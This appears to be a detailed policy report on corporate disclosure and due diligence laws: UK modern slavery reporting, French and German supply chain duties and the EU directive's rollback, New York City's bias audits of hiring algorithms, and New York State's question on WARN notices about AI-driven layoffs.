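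The bill passed from the Commons to the House of Lords on 18 November 2026, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). It is not yet law, and the fines will need further regulations. In the *Immigration and Asylum Bill policy brief* (2026), the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner welcomed the reporting changes but said they needed to go further.

Two weeks before the bill reached the Lords, the government agreed. *Responsible Business Conduct*, a statement to Parliament by the trade minister Lord Sarwar (2026), called the existing approach to forced labour "fragmented and overly reliant on voluntary action and reporting measures". The government plans a due diligence duty that would require companies to identify, assess and address human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. A regulator could order a company to withdraw goods from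 sale if they were made with forced labour and the company had not done its due diligence. Ministers have promised to legislate when parliamentary time allows but have not given a date.

The new duty would apply to companies with turnover above £350 million, almost ten times the reporting threshold. The furniture retailer and most of the 22,000 organisations that section 54 covers would still only have to report.

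## Due diligence duties in France, Germany and the EU

The duty that British ministers now plan would resemble those in laws that France passed in 2017 and Germany passed in 2021. Both laws require large companies to carry out due diligence, so a company cannot comply by truthfully admitting that it does nothing. French courts have ordered one company to rewrite its due diligence plan and another to pay damages, and a German regulator has inspected hundreds of companies. There is little good evidence on whether the laws have made workers abroad better off, and in 2025 Germany and the EU began to cut back their due diligence rules without waiting for more.

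### France's vigilance plans

France's Duty of Vigilance Law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. Each must publish a "vigilance plan" and carry it out. The plan deals with serious harm to human rights, health and safety, and the environment, at the company itself, at the subsidiaries it controls, and at the subcontractors and suppliers it regularly works with. It must contain five things, which Mondaq sets out in an article on the law:

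1. a risk map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks
2. procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers
3. actions to reduce the risks and prevent serious harm
4. an alert mechanism for reporting problems, which the company sets up in consultation with its unions
5. a system for monitoring these measures and judging whether they work

No French regulator checks the plans, but a union, campaign group or anyone else with a legitimate interest can send the company a formal notice explaining what is wrong. If the company does not fix the problem within three months, they can ask a court to order it to do so, and the judge can add a penalty for each day of delay. People harmed by the company's failure can also sue for compensation. Parliament also approved fines, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews new laws, struck them down in March 2017 because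 the law described the duties too vaguely to punish anyone for breaking them.

Chambers and Vastardis (2021), in *Human Rights Disclosure and Due Diligence Laws*, object that even the French law leaves most supervision to civil society. They would give the job mainly to a public authority that understands both human rights and company governance. Without one, they argue, a misleading report or a flawed procedure may hide the harm it was supposed to prevent. The first French cases show how much work supervision requires of a union.

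### La Poste rewrites its plan

La Poste, the state-owned postal company, was the first to lose a case under the law. The union Sud PTT sued in 2021, claiming that the company's plan "turned a blind eye" to undocumented workers at subcontractors of some subsidiaries, according to the law firm Proskauer.

In December 2023 the Paris court ordered La Poste to improve four parts of its plan. The risk map had to identify and rank specific risks instead of describing them in general terms, and the company had to base its checks on subcontractors on those risks. It also had to set up an alert mechanism after consulting the unions, and publish a real system for monitoring its measures. The judges declined to prescribe particular steps against undocumented work and left that choice to the company.

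The court also let companies withhold some details. Baker McKenzie's *France* explains that La Poste did not have to name its contractors. A company may also keep the detailed version of its risk map confidential, as long as the published version identifies the risks precisely.

La Poste appealed in March 2024, saying it wanted the court to clarify the law. In June 2025 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the whole judgment. According to the law firm Peters & Peters, the court told the company to revise its alert mechanism after proper consultation, and to improve its monitoring so it could show that its measures prevented the risks it had identified. Gide, another law firm, notes that the courts imposed no financial penalty.

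The La Poste ruling makes some kinds of boilerplate unlawful. Suppose a delivery company's plan lists "working conditions at service providers" as a risk, which any delivery company could write. After the ruling, it would have to say, for example, that small parcel firms in the big cities may employ drivers without papers, that this is among the company's most serious risks, and that it will check those firms first. Australia's law prohibits leaving out a topic, but French judges now also assess whether what the company wrote about the topic is adequate.

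The La Poste case still took four years, and it ended with a more precise risk map. That map may lead the company to check the right subcontractors, but the judges did not have to find out whether any driver's situation had improved.

### Yves Rocher pays damages

*The Yves Rocher Judgment*, by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, describes a second case, which went further. Yves Rocher, a French cosmetics company, bought a majority stake in a Turkish manufacturer in 2012. In January 2018 a Turkish union, Petrol-İş, began to recruit at the manufacturer's factory near Istanbul, and within a few months 157 of the 379 workers had joined. In May the subsidiary dismissed 132 people, many of whom had taken part in the campaign. The parent company commissioned an audit and changed the local management. In March 2019 it reached a settlement that covered 126 of the dismissed workers.

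In April 2020 the union and two campaign groups, Sherpa and ActionAid France, sent Yves Rocher a formal notice. The company replied that it had published its plans for 2017 and 2018, but it had not filed them with the commercial court registry until that June. The union, the campaign groups and some of the workers sued in March 2022, and the Paris court ruled in March 2026.

Yves Rocher argued that Turkish law governed the dispute because the harm happened in Turkey. The court disagreed, because the French parliament had meant its law to protect people abroad and the parent company made its decisions in France. The court then found the company at fault because its plans covered suppliers and subcontractors but not the subsidiaries it controlled. Yves Rocher said it had deliberately started with the firms it had less control over. The court accepted that a company can deal with the most serious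 and most likely risks first, but not that it can leave out a whole category of its business.

It was harder to show that the bad plan had caused the dismissals. When the Constitutional Council reviewed the law in 2017, it said that a company is liable only if its failure directly caused the harm. Yves Rocher argued that local managers had dismissed the workers, and that a better plan would at most have made the dismissals less likely. The court asked instead whether the parent company could reasonably have prevented the harm, given what it knew or could have known. An audit before the 2012 purchase had warned that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions.

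The damages were small. Of the 81 workers who sued, 72 had signed the 2019 settlement and could not claim again. Six of the other nine received €8,000 each, and the union received €40,000. The total was €88,000, plus symbolic sums for the two campaign groups, nearly eight years after the first dismissals. The claimants had also wanted the court to order changes to the company's conduct, but Yves Rocher sold the Turkish subsidiaries in 2024, so there was little left for the court to order.

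The judgment may matter more for its effect on companies' incentives. In Britain, a lawyer who reads a draft modern slavery statement has good reason to delete any risk it mentions, whereas in France leaving out a risk can now be the fault that makes the company liable. The court also held that neither Yves Rocher's code of conduct nor the steps it took after the dismissals made up for the bad plan. Researchers who studied the British statements had feared that judges would come to accept such policies as a defence, but this court did not.

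A cautious company could list every conceivable risk, which would tell readers very little. The requirement to rank the risks should make this harder, but courts will have to check the ranking, and they can do so only if somebody sues.

### Germany's regulator

Germany gave supervision to a public authority, as Chambers and Vastardis recommend. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces the Supply Chain Act, which took effect in January 2023 for companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany and in January 2024 for those with at least 1,000. The lower threshold covers roughly 5,000 companies.

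Every year, a hypothetical bicycle maker with 1,500 employees has to analyse the risks in its own plants and at its direct suppliers, such as a firm in Taiwan that welds its frames. It must issue a policy statement, take steps to prevent abuses, and act when it finds one. If the frame maker is holding its migrant workers' passports, the bicycle maker must work out with it how to end this, and should break off the relationship only as a last resort. It has to look further upstream, at the smelter that supplies the aluminium, only if it has concrete indications of abuse there. It also needs a complaints procedure open to people throughout the supply chain, and it must document all this and publish an annual report.

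BAFA can fine companies, with fines of up to 2 percent of annual turnover for the largest, and public bodies can exclude offenders from contracts. The act creates no new right to damages, so a worker at the frame maker would normally complain to the company or ask BAFA to act.

Many workers would not know that they could. In a parliamentary question, opposition MPs in the Bundestag pointed out that companies do not have to disclose their suppliers and that BAFA publishes no list of the companies the law covers. A seamstress may therefore not know which German companies she sews for, or whether the law applies to them.

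Even so, according to Green MPs, BAFA received 290 complaints in 2024 and carried out 851 inspections on its own initiative, and it found that most companies were doing well or very well. The MPs' account appears in the Bundestag's *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026), a written government answer to their questions and the best source on BAFA's work.

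A good result in these inspections is only modest evidence about suppliers. The routine inspections that BAFA has opened since November 2024 focus on a company's risk analysis and policy statement, so the bicycle maker can pass by following the right procedure, whatever happens at the frame maker. Between January and May 2026, BAFA completed 164 routine inspections and found a violation in 14, about one in twelve. In 103 of them, it gave the company guidance on what to improve.

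BAFA is much slower to handle requests from people who say a company has harmed them. From January to late June 2026 it received 137 requests to act and opened 85 inspections. It completed three, of which one ended with guidance to the company, BAFA rejected another as unfounded, and it discontinued the third. *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, a review of the law's first two years by the German Protestant charity Brot für die Welt, had already concluded that the procedure led to hardly any effective remedy. BAFA also closed 14 fine proceedings between January 2025 and June 2026, but the government did not say whether any ended in a fine.

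### How Germany relaxed the law without passing a bill

In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to ease the act until an EU directive replaced it. Companies would no longer have to publish annual reports but would still have to document what they did, and BAFA would have fewer grounds for fines. According to Pitz's expert statement to parliament, the previous government had also wanted a narrower law and had talked of cutting the number of companies covered to about a third.

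The Bundestag held a first reading of the bill on 16 January 2026 and had not voted by late August. The economics ministry had already instructed BAFA on 26 September 2025 to stop reviewing companies' reports and to limit fines to serious allegations. In November BAFA switched off the online form for submitting the reports, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026). The government told the Green MPs that it wanted to avoid legal uncertainty while parliament considered the bill. As a result, the main parts of the bill have applied in practice since autumn 2025, although parliament has not passed it.

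KPMG Law's *Supply Chain Act* (2025) predicted that ending the reporting duty would probably have little practical significance. The bicycle maker would still have to analyse its risks and deal with abuses, but it would not have to tell the public about them. The amended act would therefore be the opposite of a disclosure mandate. Campaigners would have less to read and compare, and enforcement would depend even more on BAFA.

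BAFA has meanwhile lost much of its capacity to enforce the act. Its supply chain department has 101 posts, but in mid-2026 only 40 people were working on the act, while 43 were temporarily doing other jobs, such as handling subsidies for electric cars. In August, ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* put the number working on enforcement at 38 and reported an internal letter in which the ministry welcomed the use of the department's staff elsewhere. Two people were running the department's eight units.

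| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine inspections opened | 308 in 2025, of about 1,100 planned | None listed for January to May 2026 |
| Inspections completed per month | 43 (January to September 2025) | 41 (October 2025 to May 2026) |
| Fine proceedings closed | 11 (January to September 2025) | 3 (October 2025 to May 2026) |

The second row shows how an enforcement record can mislead. BAFA kept completing inspections at almost the same rate because it was working through old cases. In the first five months of 2026, it opened only 13 new inspections on its own initiative, all in response to tip-offs. The government maintains that BAFA fully meets its legal obligations.

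Germany's experience shows that enforcement by a regulator has a drawback as well as advantages. A regulator can inspect companies that campaigners have never heard of, and workers can complain to it without a lawyer. But the minister responsible for it can give it instructions and move its staff, whereas a minister can't stop a French union from suing.

### What researchers know about the effects

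In July 2025 MPs from the far-right AfD asked the German government which labour, human rights and environmental standards had improved since the act took effect. The government replied, in the Bundestag's *Quantitative Ergebnisse der Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzgebung der Bundesregierung* (2025), that it would collect this information systematically in a later evaluation, and that studies, media reports and feedback from companies and campaign groups already showed positive effects. That may be true, but after two and a half years the government still could not put a number on any improvement, even though it had required thousands of companies to write reports.

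Germanwatch and Misereor, which both want a stricter law, based *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz?* (2026) on 21 interviews with experts between July and December 2025. Interviews can show how a company came to change its purchasing, but not how many companies did so, and with a sample this small the results depend heavily on which experts were chosen. The paper reports that talk of weakening the law slowed companies' work on it. This is plausible, since companies have good reason to stop preparing for a rule they expect to disappear.

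Opponents of the law fear that it drives buyers out of poor countries, as the conflict minerals rule did in the Congo. iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung*, from an employer-funded German research institute, reports that German imports of goods from developing countries fell by 22 percent in 2023, the law's first year. It attributes part of the fall to the law and expects the EU's rules to have a similar effect.

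The figure compares one year with the year before and has no comparison group. Germany's imports from all countries fell by roughly a tenth in 2023, partly because energy prices had been exceptionally high in 2022. That leaves a gap of about 12 percentage points, some of which probably reflects what poorer countries sell, since demand for clothing, for example, can fall faster than demand for machinery. In 2023 the act covered only companies with 3,000 or more employees. A better test would compare German imports, product by product, with those of similar countries without such a law, like Italy or Spain.

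Small suppliers say that large customers pass the work down to them, but the evidence on this is no better. A screw maker with 60 employees is outside the act, but if it sells to 20 covered companies it may receive 20 different questionnaires. This cost is plausible and could be considerable, but BAFA's inspection figures don't include it. The estimates for conflict minerals don't help much either, because they mostly cover the companies that filed reports, not the suppliers that answered their questions.

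It is also hard to judge the typical vigilance plan from the French rulings, because unions and campaign groups choose which companies to sue. They presumably pick those whose plans look weakest or whose workers have the strongest evidence.

### The EU's directive shrinks

In 2024 the EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which member states then had to write into their own law. It would have extended a duty like the French and German ones to large companies throughout the EU, enforced by regulators, with a common rule on when victims could claim damages. In February 2025, before any company had to comply, the European Commission proposed to cut the directive back as part of Omnibus I, a package it presented as a way to reduce bureaucracy.

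The European Parliament rejected a first proposed negotiating position on the cuts, then approved one on 13 November 2025, according to the consultancy Rödl (2025). The centre-right European People's Party won that vote with support from parties further to the right. The changes took effect in March 2026.

| | 2024 directive | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
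| Companies from outside the EU | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |
| Companies must comply | In stages from 2027 | From 2029 |
| Damages for victims | Common EU rule | National law decides |
| Climate plan | Required | Dropped |

The higher thresholds exclude about 70 percent of the companies that the original directive would have covered, according to estimates that Grabosch (2026) cites in a legal opinion for Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, a German alliance of campaign groups. The effect would be greater in Germany if it adopted them, because German law starts at 1,000 employees and has no turnover threshold. Grabosch expects that about 95 percent of the companies now covered there would drop out, leaving around 250. The government expects only 150 to remain, according to a legal opinion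 that Oxfam published. Omnibus I also narrowed the EU's separate rules on sustainability reports, which will now apply only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover (Government of Liechtenstein, 2026).

Negotiators also considered limiting the duty to direct suppliers. Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin argued against this because some Congolese ore had reached American supply chains through opaque jurisdictions, and a company that questions only its direct suppliers would not notice it. The final directive extends beyond direct suppliers and lets companies concentrate on the parts of the chain where abuse is most likely.

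Business groups say companies cannot afford these duties while the German economy is stagnating. The Bavarian Business Association wants parliament to abolish the German act, or at least suspend it, according to Lobbyregister's *Abschaffung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichten-Änderungsgesetz* (2026). The association's complaint about reports and forms is strongest for companies just above the threshold with few risky suppliers, and weaker for a clothing group with 4,000 employees and factories in Bangladesh, which the new EU threshold also exempts. The iwd article warns that even the reduced directive may lead companies to buy less from poor countries with opaque production, but this warning rests largely on the 22 percent figure.

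Campaigners reply that German companies had only voluntary commitments before 2023, and that the new thresholds would return most of them to that. They also point to a clause in the directive that is meant to stop member states from using it to weaken existing laws (van Rinsum, 2026, *Reformpaket der Koalition*). Grabosch adds that courts and scholars increasingly recognise a principle that governments may lower their protection of human rights only under strict conditions. The German coalition evidently thinks it can lower protection, because on 1 July 2026 it agreed to adopt the directive "one to one".

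The coalition had planned to do so in autumn 2026. In December, *Lieferkettengesetz* (Koch, 2026) reported that the government was still working on weakening the law. Germanwatch, Misereor and Oxfam were asking the government to strengthen it instead by adding a right to damages, so that workers abroad could sue more easily in German courts. Until parliament decides, the bicycle maker has to analyse its risks every year but has nowhere to submit its report.

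## New York City's published audits of hiring algorithms

Supply chain laws mostly concern harm at other companies, often in other countries, whereas New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, concerns software that employers use themselves. Since July 2023, employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools have had to get a yearly audit of whether the tool favours one sex or race and publish the results. No government had required such audits of commercial software before, so the law is an early test of whether organisations will publish evidence of how the AI systems they use affect people. Very few employers have published audit results, and because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, outsiders can rarely tell who has broken it.

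### An audit with no pass mark

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its implementing rules let a hotel chain, for example, use software to score applicants for front desk jobs in Manhattan only if an independent auditor has tested the software within the past year. The auditor must not have worked on the software or have a financial interest in the chain or the developer. The chain must post, in the jobs section of its website, a summary of the results and the date it began using the software.

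The chain must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for a different process, but the chain can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

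New York City's audit requirement goes further than a disclosure mandate, because an employer can't comply by admitting that it has never tested its hiring software, but the requirement is weaker than a due diligence duty, because the employer doesn't have to act on a bad result.

The duty to audit falls on the company using the algorithm, although the developer often has the data. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners who work with the law. Some described developers as reluctant to release data, and one called getting their cooperation one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. A hotel chain that uses a hiring algorithm depends on its supplier for information, as a drill maker does when it traces its tin, but the hotel chain has only one supplier to ask, and that supplier probably knows the answer.

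### How the impact ratio works

The auditor's main task is to calculate an *impact ratio* for each group of applicants. If the software passes or rejects people, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who go forward, and compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

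*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool passes 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50 and 40 percent. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives a ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. The auditor repeats this for seven racial and ethnic categories and for each combination of sex and race, which produces 23 ratios per tool.

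Many tools give applicants a score instead. The auditor finds the median, the score that half of all applicants exceed, and compares the share of each group that scored above it.

Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but not as proof. Local Law 144 does not mention this "four-fifths rule" and sets no minimum ratio. Most of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had to deal with the rule anyway, because their clients worried about it.

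### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits. Acting as job seekers, the students searched each employer's website and job listings for up to half an hour. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what they had missed. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

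The study could not show that any particular one of these employers broke the law, so it does not establish that about 95 percent of them did. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law would not apply to the hotel chain if it told its managers to give the score and the interview equal weight, but it would apply to a rival that used the same software and gave the score slightly more weight.

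Whether New York City's law covers an employer depends partly on how much weight its managers give to an algorithm's score, which outsiders can't look up. Britain's Modern Slavery Act instead applies to companies above a certain turnover, which is often public. A New York employer with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, may never have heard of the law, or may have an audit it hasn't published. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Similarly, when a layoff notice doesn't mention AI, its reader can't tell whether AI played a part.

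Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York City. This is a form of diversion, though some of the city's job seekers may welcome it.

Civil society groups predicted this loophole when the city was drafting its rules. They asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers would use it to declare themselves exempt, according to Groves and colleagues. Industry groups asked the city to keep the test, and the city did.

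### Why publishing is the riskier choice

Suppose the hotel chain's audit shows an impact ratio of 0.7 for Black women. If the chain publishes this, a rejected applicant's lawyer can cite it in a discrimination suit, and federal regulators can use it to open an investigation. If the chain publishes nothing, it probably risks at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, in penalties under Local Law 144, and only if the city notices. Wright and colleagues point out that discrimination cases can cost much more, and that no federal body has offered employers a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to hold a published audit against them.

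Some evidence suggests that employers respond to this incentive. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet *Auditing Work* reports that auditors believe many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors benefit commercially if people believe biased tools are common, so their estimate may be too high. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may just have stopped using the tool in the city.

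A British company that worries about lawsuits can make its modern slavery statement vaguer. An impact ratio is a number, which is harder to make vague, so a cautious employer in New York has more reason to publish nothing.

Illinois has a more direct rule. Since January 2026, its human rights law has required employers to give notice about AI in employment decisions and banned its discriminatory use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026), lawyers who wrote about both laws. An Illinois employer can therefore break the law if its software discriminates, even if it has given the required notice.

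### What the published audits are worth

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every published audit they could find. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. They had 25 reports for 2023 but found 2024 successors for only 13. Some employers had posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier results.

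At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. That share is much higher than nine ratios out of 386, but an audit can contain two dozen ratios or more. Around half of the audits could therefore include a low ratio even if only 2 or 3 percent of all ratios were low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where the groups are smaller and chance matters more.

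Chance can greatly change the ratio for a small group. In the city's own worked example, two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women scored above the median, which gives them a ratio of 0.67. If one more had scored above it, the ratio would have been about 1. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and in the reports that Wright and colleagues read, they omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason. Most of those were for Indigenous groups, who are among the people with the most reason to worry about biased hiring.

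Auditors have other objections to the metric. One told Groves and colleagues that the usual practice is to decide which groups to compare before looking at the data, whereas the city's formula uses whichever group did best as the comparison. Another complained that the city switched from the average score to the median while auditors were preparing, which caused delays and extra work. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm built software to automate the audits, also list the impact ratio among the problems lawmakers elsewhere should address.

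The median is a poor guide to what happens to applicants, because few employers interview half of them. Suppose the hotel chain's software scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 0.48 ÷ 0.52 = 0.92, which is close to parity. But the chain interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 14 of them are men. The women's ratio for interviews is 0.06 ÷ 0.14 = 0.43, yet the chain could comply fully by publishing only the first ratio.

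Employers can fairly object that the ratio may also make a tool look worse than it is. It doesn't account for qualifications, so a tool that correctly favours Spanish speakers for a job that needs Spanish will produce unequal rates. An auditor can explain this in the report, but a headline or a lawyer's letter may omit the explanation.

Missing data is probably a bigger problem than the formula. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. The tool in the earlier example passed 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If it also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all of them were women, the women's rate would be 40 out of 120, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If it passed all 20 instead, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below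 0.8. That assumes that all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question, which is unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure dropped to 28 percent.

Some audits hardly tested the tool. When an employer has too few past applicants, the auditor can use made-up test data, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor generated the scores with a random number function, so the results did not show how the software treats people. Employers can also share an audit that pools data from several companies, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

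The rules leave much of the audit to the auditor's judgement. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city did not specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that "would give stellar results".

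The law has had some benefits. The same auditor said the work had led clients to think about how they used AI and to write it down, often for the first time. Researchers could find these faults only because some employers had published their numbers. Another interviewee saw the law as a first attempt that was bound to be flawed but had to come before better ones.

### How the city enforced it

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reported on how well the department's enforcement worked from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Hoodline (2026), the department had received two complaints.

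The small number of complaints is weak evidence that applicants were content, because many complaints may never have reached the department. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never got there, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants who never received a notice also probably don't know that there is anything to complain about.

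The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt, whose own firm conducts bias audits, explain that the 32 names came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The department's review therefore could not catch employers that had failed to publish one.

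The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined the ones most likely to reach the silent employers, which were to study why it received so few complaints and to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

The department has since become more active. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing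 existing laws. That could improve enforcement of Local Law 144, although the department is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised prices and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, which affect far more New Yorkers.

A City Council bill from May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a single study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees.

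Neither measure would stop a private employer from deciding that its own tool is exempt. The department's most useful promise to the Comptroller may therefore be to interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. An inspector has to see how the hotel chain's managers use the scores to know whether the law covers the chain.

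## New York's layoff form and the states that followed

New York City let employers decide whether its hiring law covered their software, and New York State similarly lets them decide whether technology contributed to a mass layoff. Since March 2025, the state's Department of Labor has asked employers this when they announce a mass layoff, and none said yes in the first year. California and Connecticut then passed laws that fix some of the problems with New York's question but still rely on employers to determine what caused a layoff and admit it.

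### The box on the form

A *WARN notice* is the advance notice of a mass layoff that US federal and state laws require from larger employers. It gives workers time to look for new jobs and officials time to arrange help. The name comes from the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025), the federal act applies to employers with at least 100 employees that lay off 50 or more at one site. They must give 60 days' notice but don't have to give a reason. New York requires 90 days' notice from employers with 50 or more employees that lay off at least 25 people who make up a third of the staff at a site.

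Governor Kathy Hochul announced the new question in January 2025, and the department added it to the online form that March. The employer ticks a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. It must then specify on a second screen whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*.

An imaginary insurer has 200 people in a claims office in Albany. It buys software that reads claim forms, and over the next year it does not replace 30 people who leave. It also loses a large client. It then lays off 60 of the remaining 170 people, more than a third, so it has to file a notice. Whoever fills in the form must decide whether the software contributed to the layoffs. If the insurer had laid off 40 people instead, it would have filed nothing, although the office would have lost 70 of its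 200 jobs.

The state's labour commissioner, Roberta Reardon, told Bloomberg Law that defining an AI-related layoff would be a challenge. But she wanted the data, partly because it was "coming from the employer, not just somebody making it up".

### The first results

Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reported that, nearly a year after the change, 162 employers had filed more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers. None of the notices cited AI. In May 2026, National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* reported the same result. Employers gave reasons such as economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation. In December 2026 Giella still reported no notice that cited AI, but she was describing the year after the change, so her account may not include the latest filings.

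Other sources give very different pictures of the same period. Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the firm's total for all causes at 692,510. The firm records the reasons employers give in their announcements. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out that this is not an independent measure of what drove each cut.

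An announced cut is also only a plan. Haver Analytics' *Challenger Layoffs Remained High* (2009) noted that companies make many of the cuts through early retirement or by not replacing people who leave, and never make others. In November 2026, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. A company with such a plan files a WARN notice only when it is about to lay off enough people at one site, which may be years later or never.

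The monthly figures suggest that the count partly reflects when companies choose to talk about AI. Employers cited it for 112,713 cuts through July, or about 16,000 a month. In November they cited it for 28 percent of 75,321 cuts, or about 21,000, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). That leaves fewer than 9,000 for August, September and October together. It seems unlikely that software nearly stopped replacing people for those three months, and a few large announcements can change the total a lot.

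*Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (New York Fed, 2025) describes a survey of businesses in New York City's wider region. In August 2025, 40 percent of service firms were using AI for more than looking up information. Of those, 1 percent had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months, while 12 percent had hired fewer people, 11 percent had hired more and just over a third had retrained staff. Across all service firms, about one in 250 had laid people off because of AI (0.40 × 0.01). No manufacturer reported AI layoffs.

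| Source | What it counts | To whom the employer names AI as the cause | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's WARN notices | Workers in mass layoffs at sites in the state | The state labour department | Small or gradual cuts and unfilled posts |
| Challenger, Gray and Christmas | Job cuts that US employers announce | The public and investors | Cuts that nobody announces, and whether announced cuts happen |
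| New York Fed survey | Firms in the region that changed their workforce | A central bank, which publishes only totals | How many jobs each firm cut |

All three rely on the employer's own account, so agreement among them would not prove that the account was right.

New York's zero looks less suspicious when compared with figures for 2025, when employers filed most of the notices. Employers cited AI for 21 percent of the job cuts that Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted in 2026, but for only 4.7 percent in the first eleven months of 2025. At that lower rate, seven or eight of New York's 162 employers would have ticked the box. But companies that cite AI may be unusually large. If their cuts were typically ten times the size of other companies', they would make up only about one employer in 200, and New York could easily have had none. A zero for all of 2026 would be much harder to explain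 this way.

### Why the box stayed empty

The simplest explanation is that AI caused few of these layoffs. The New York Fed's survey supports this, since the bank does not name firms and they risk little by answering truthfully. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October 2026 that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Oddly, though, 10 percent of AI-using service firms in the survey reported AI layoffs in 2024, ten times the share a year later, when more firms were using AI. Either the sample is small enough for a handful of firms to change the result, or firms disagree about what counts as an AI layoff. The survey also predates the sharp rise in announcements in 2026.

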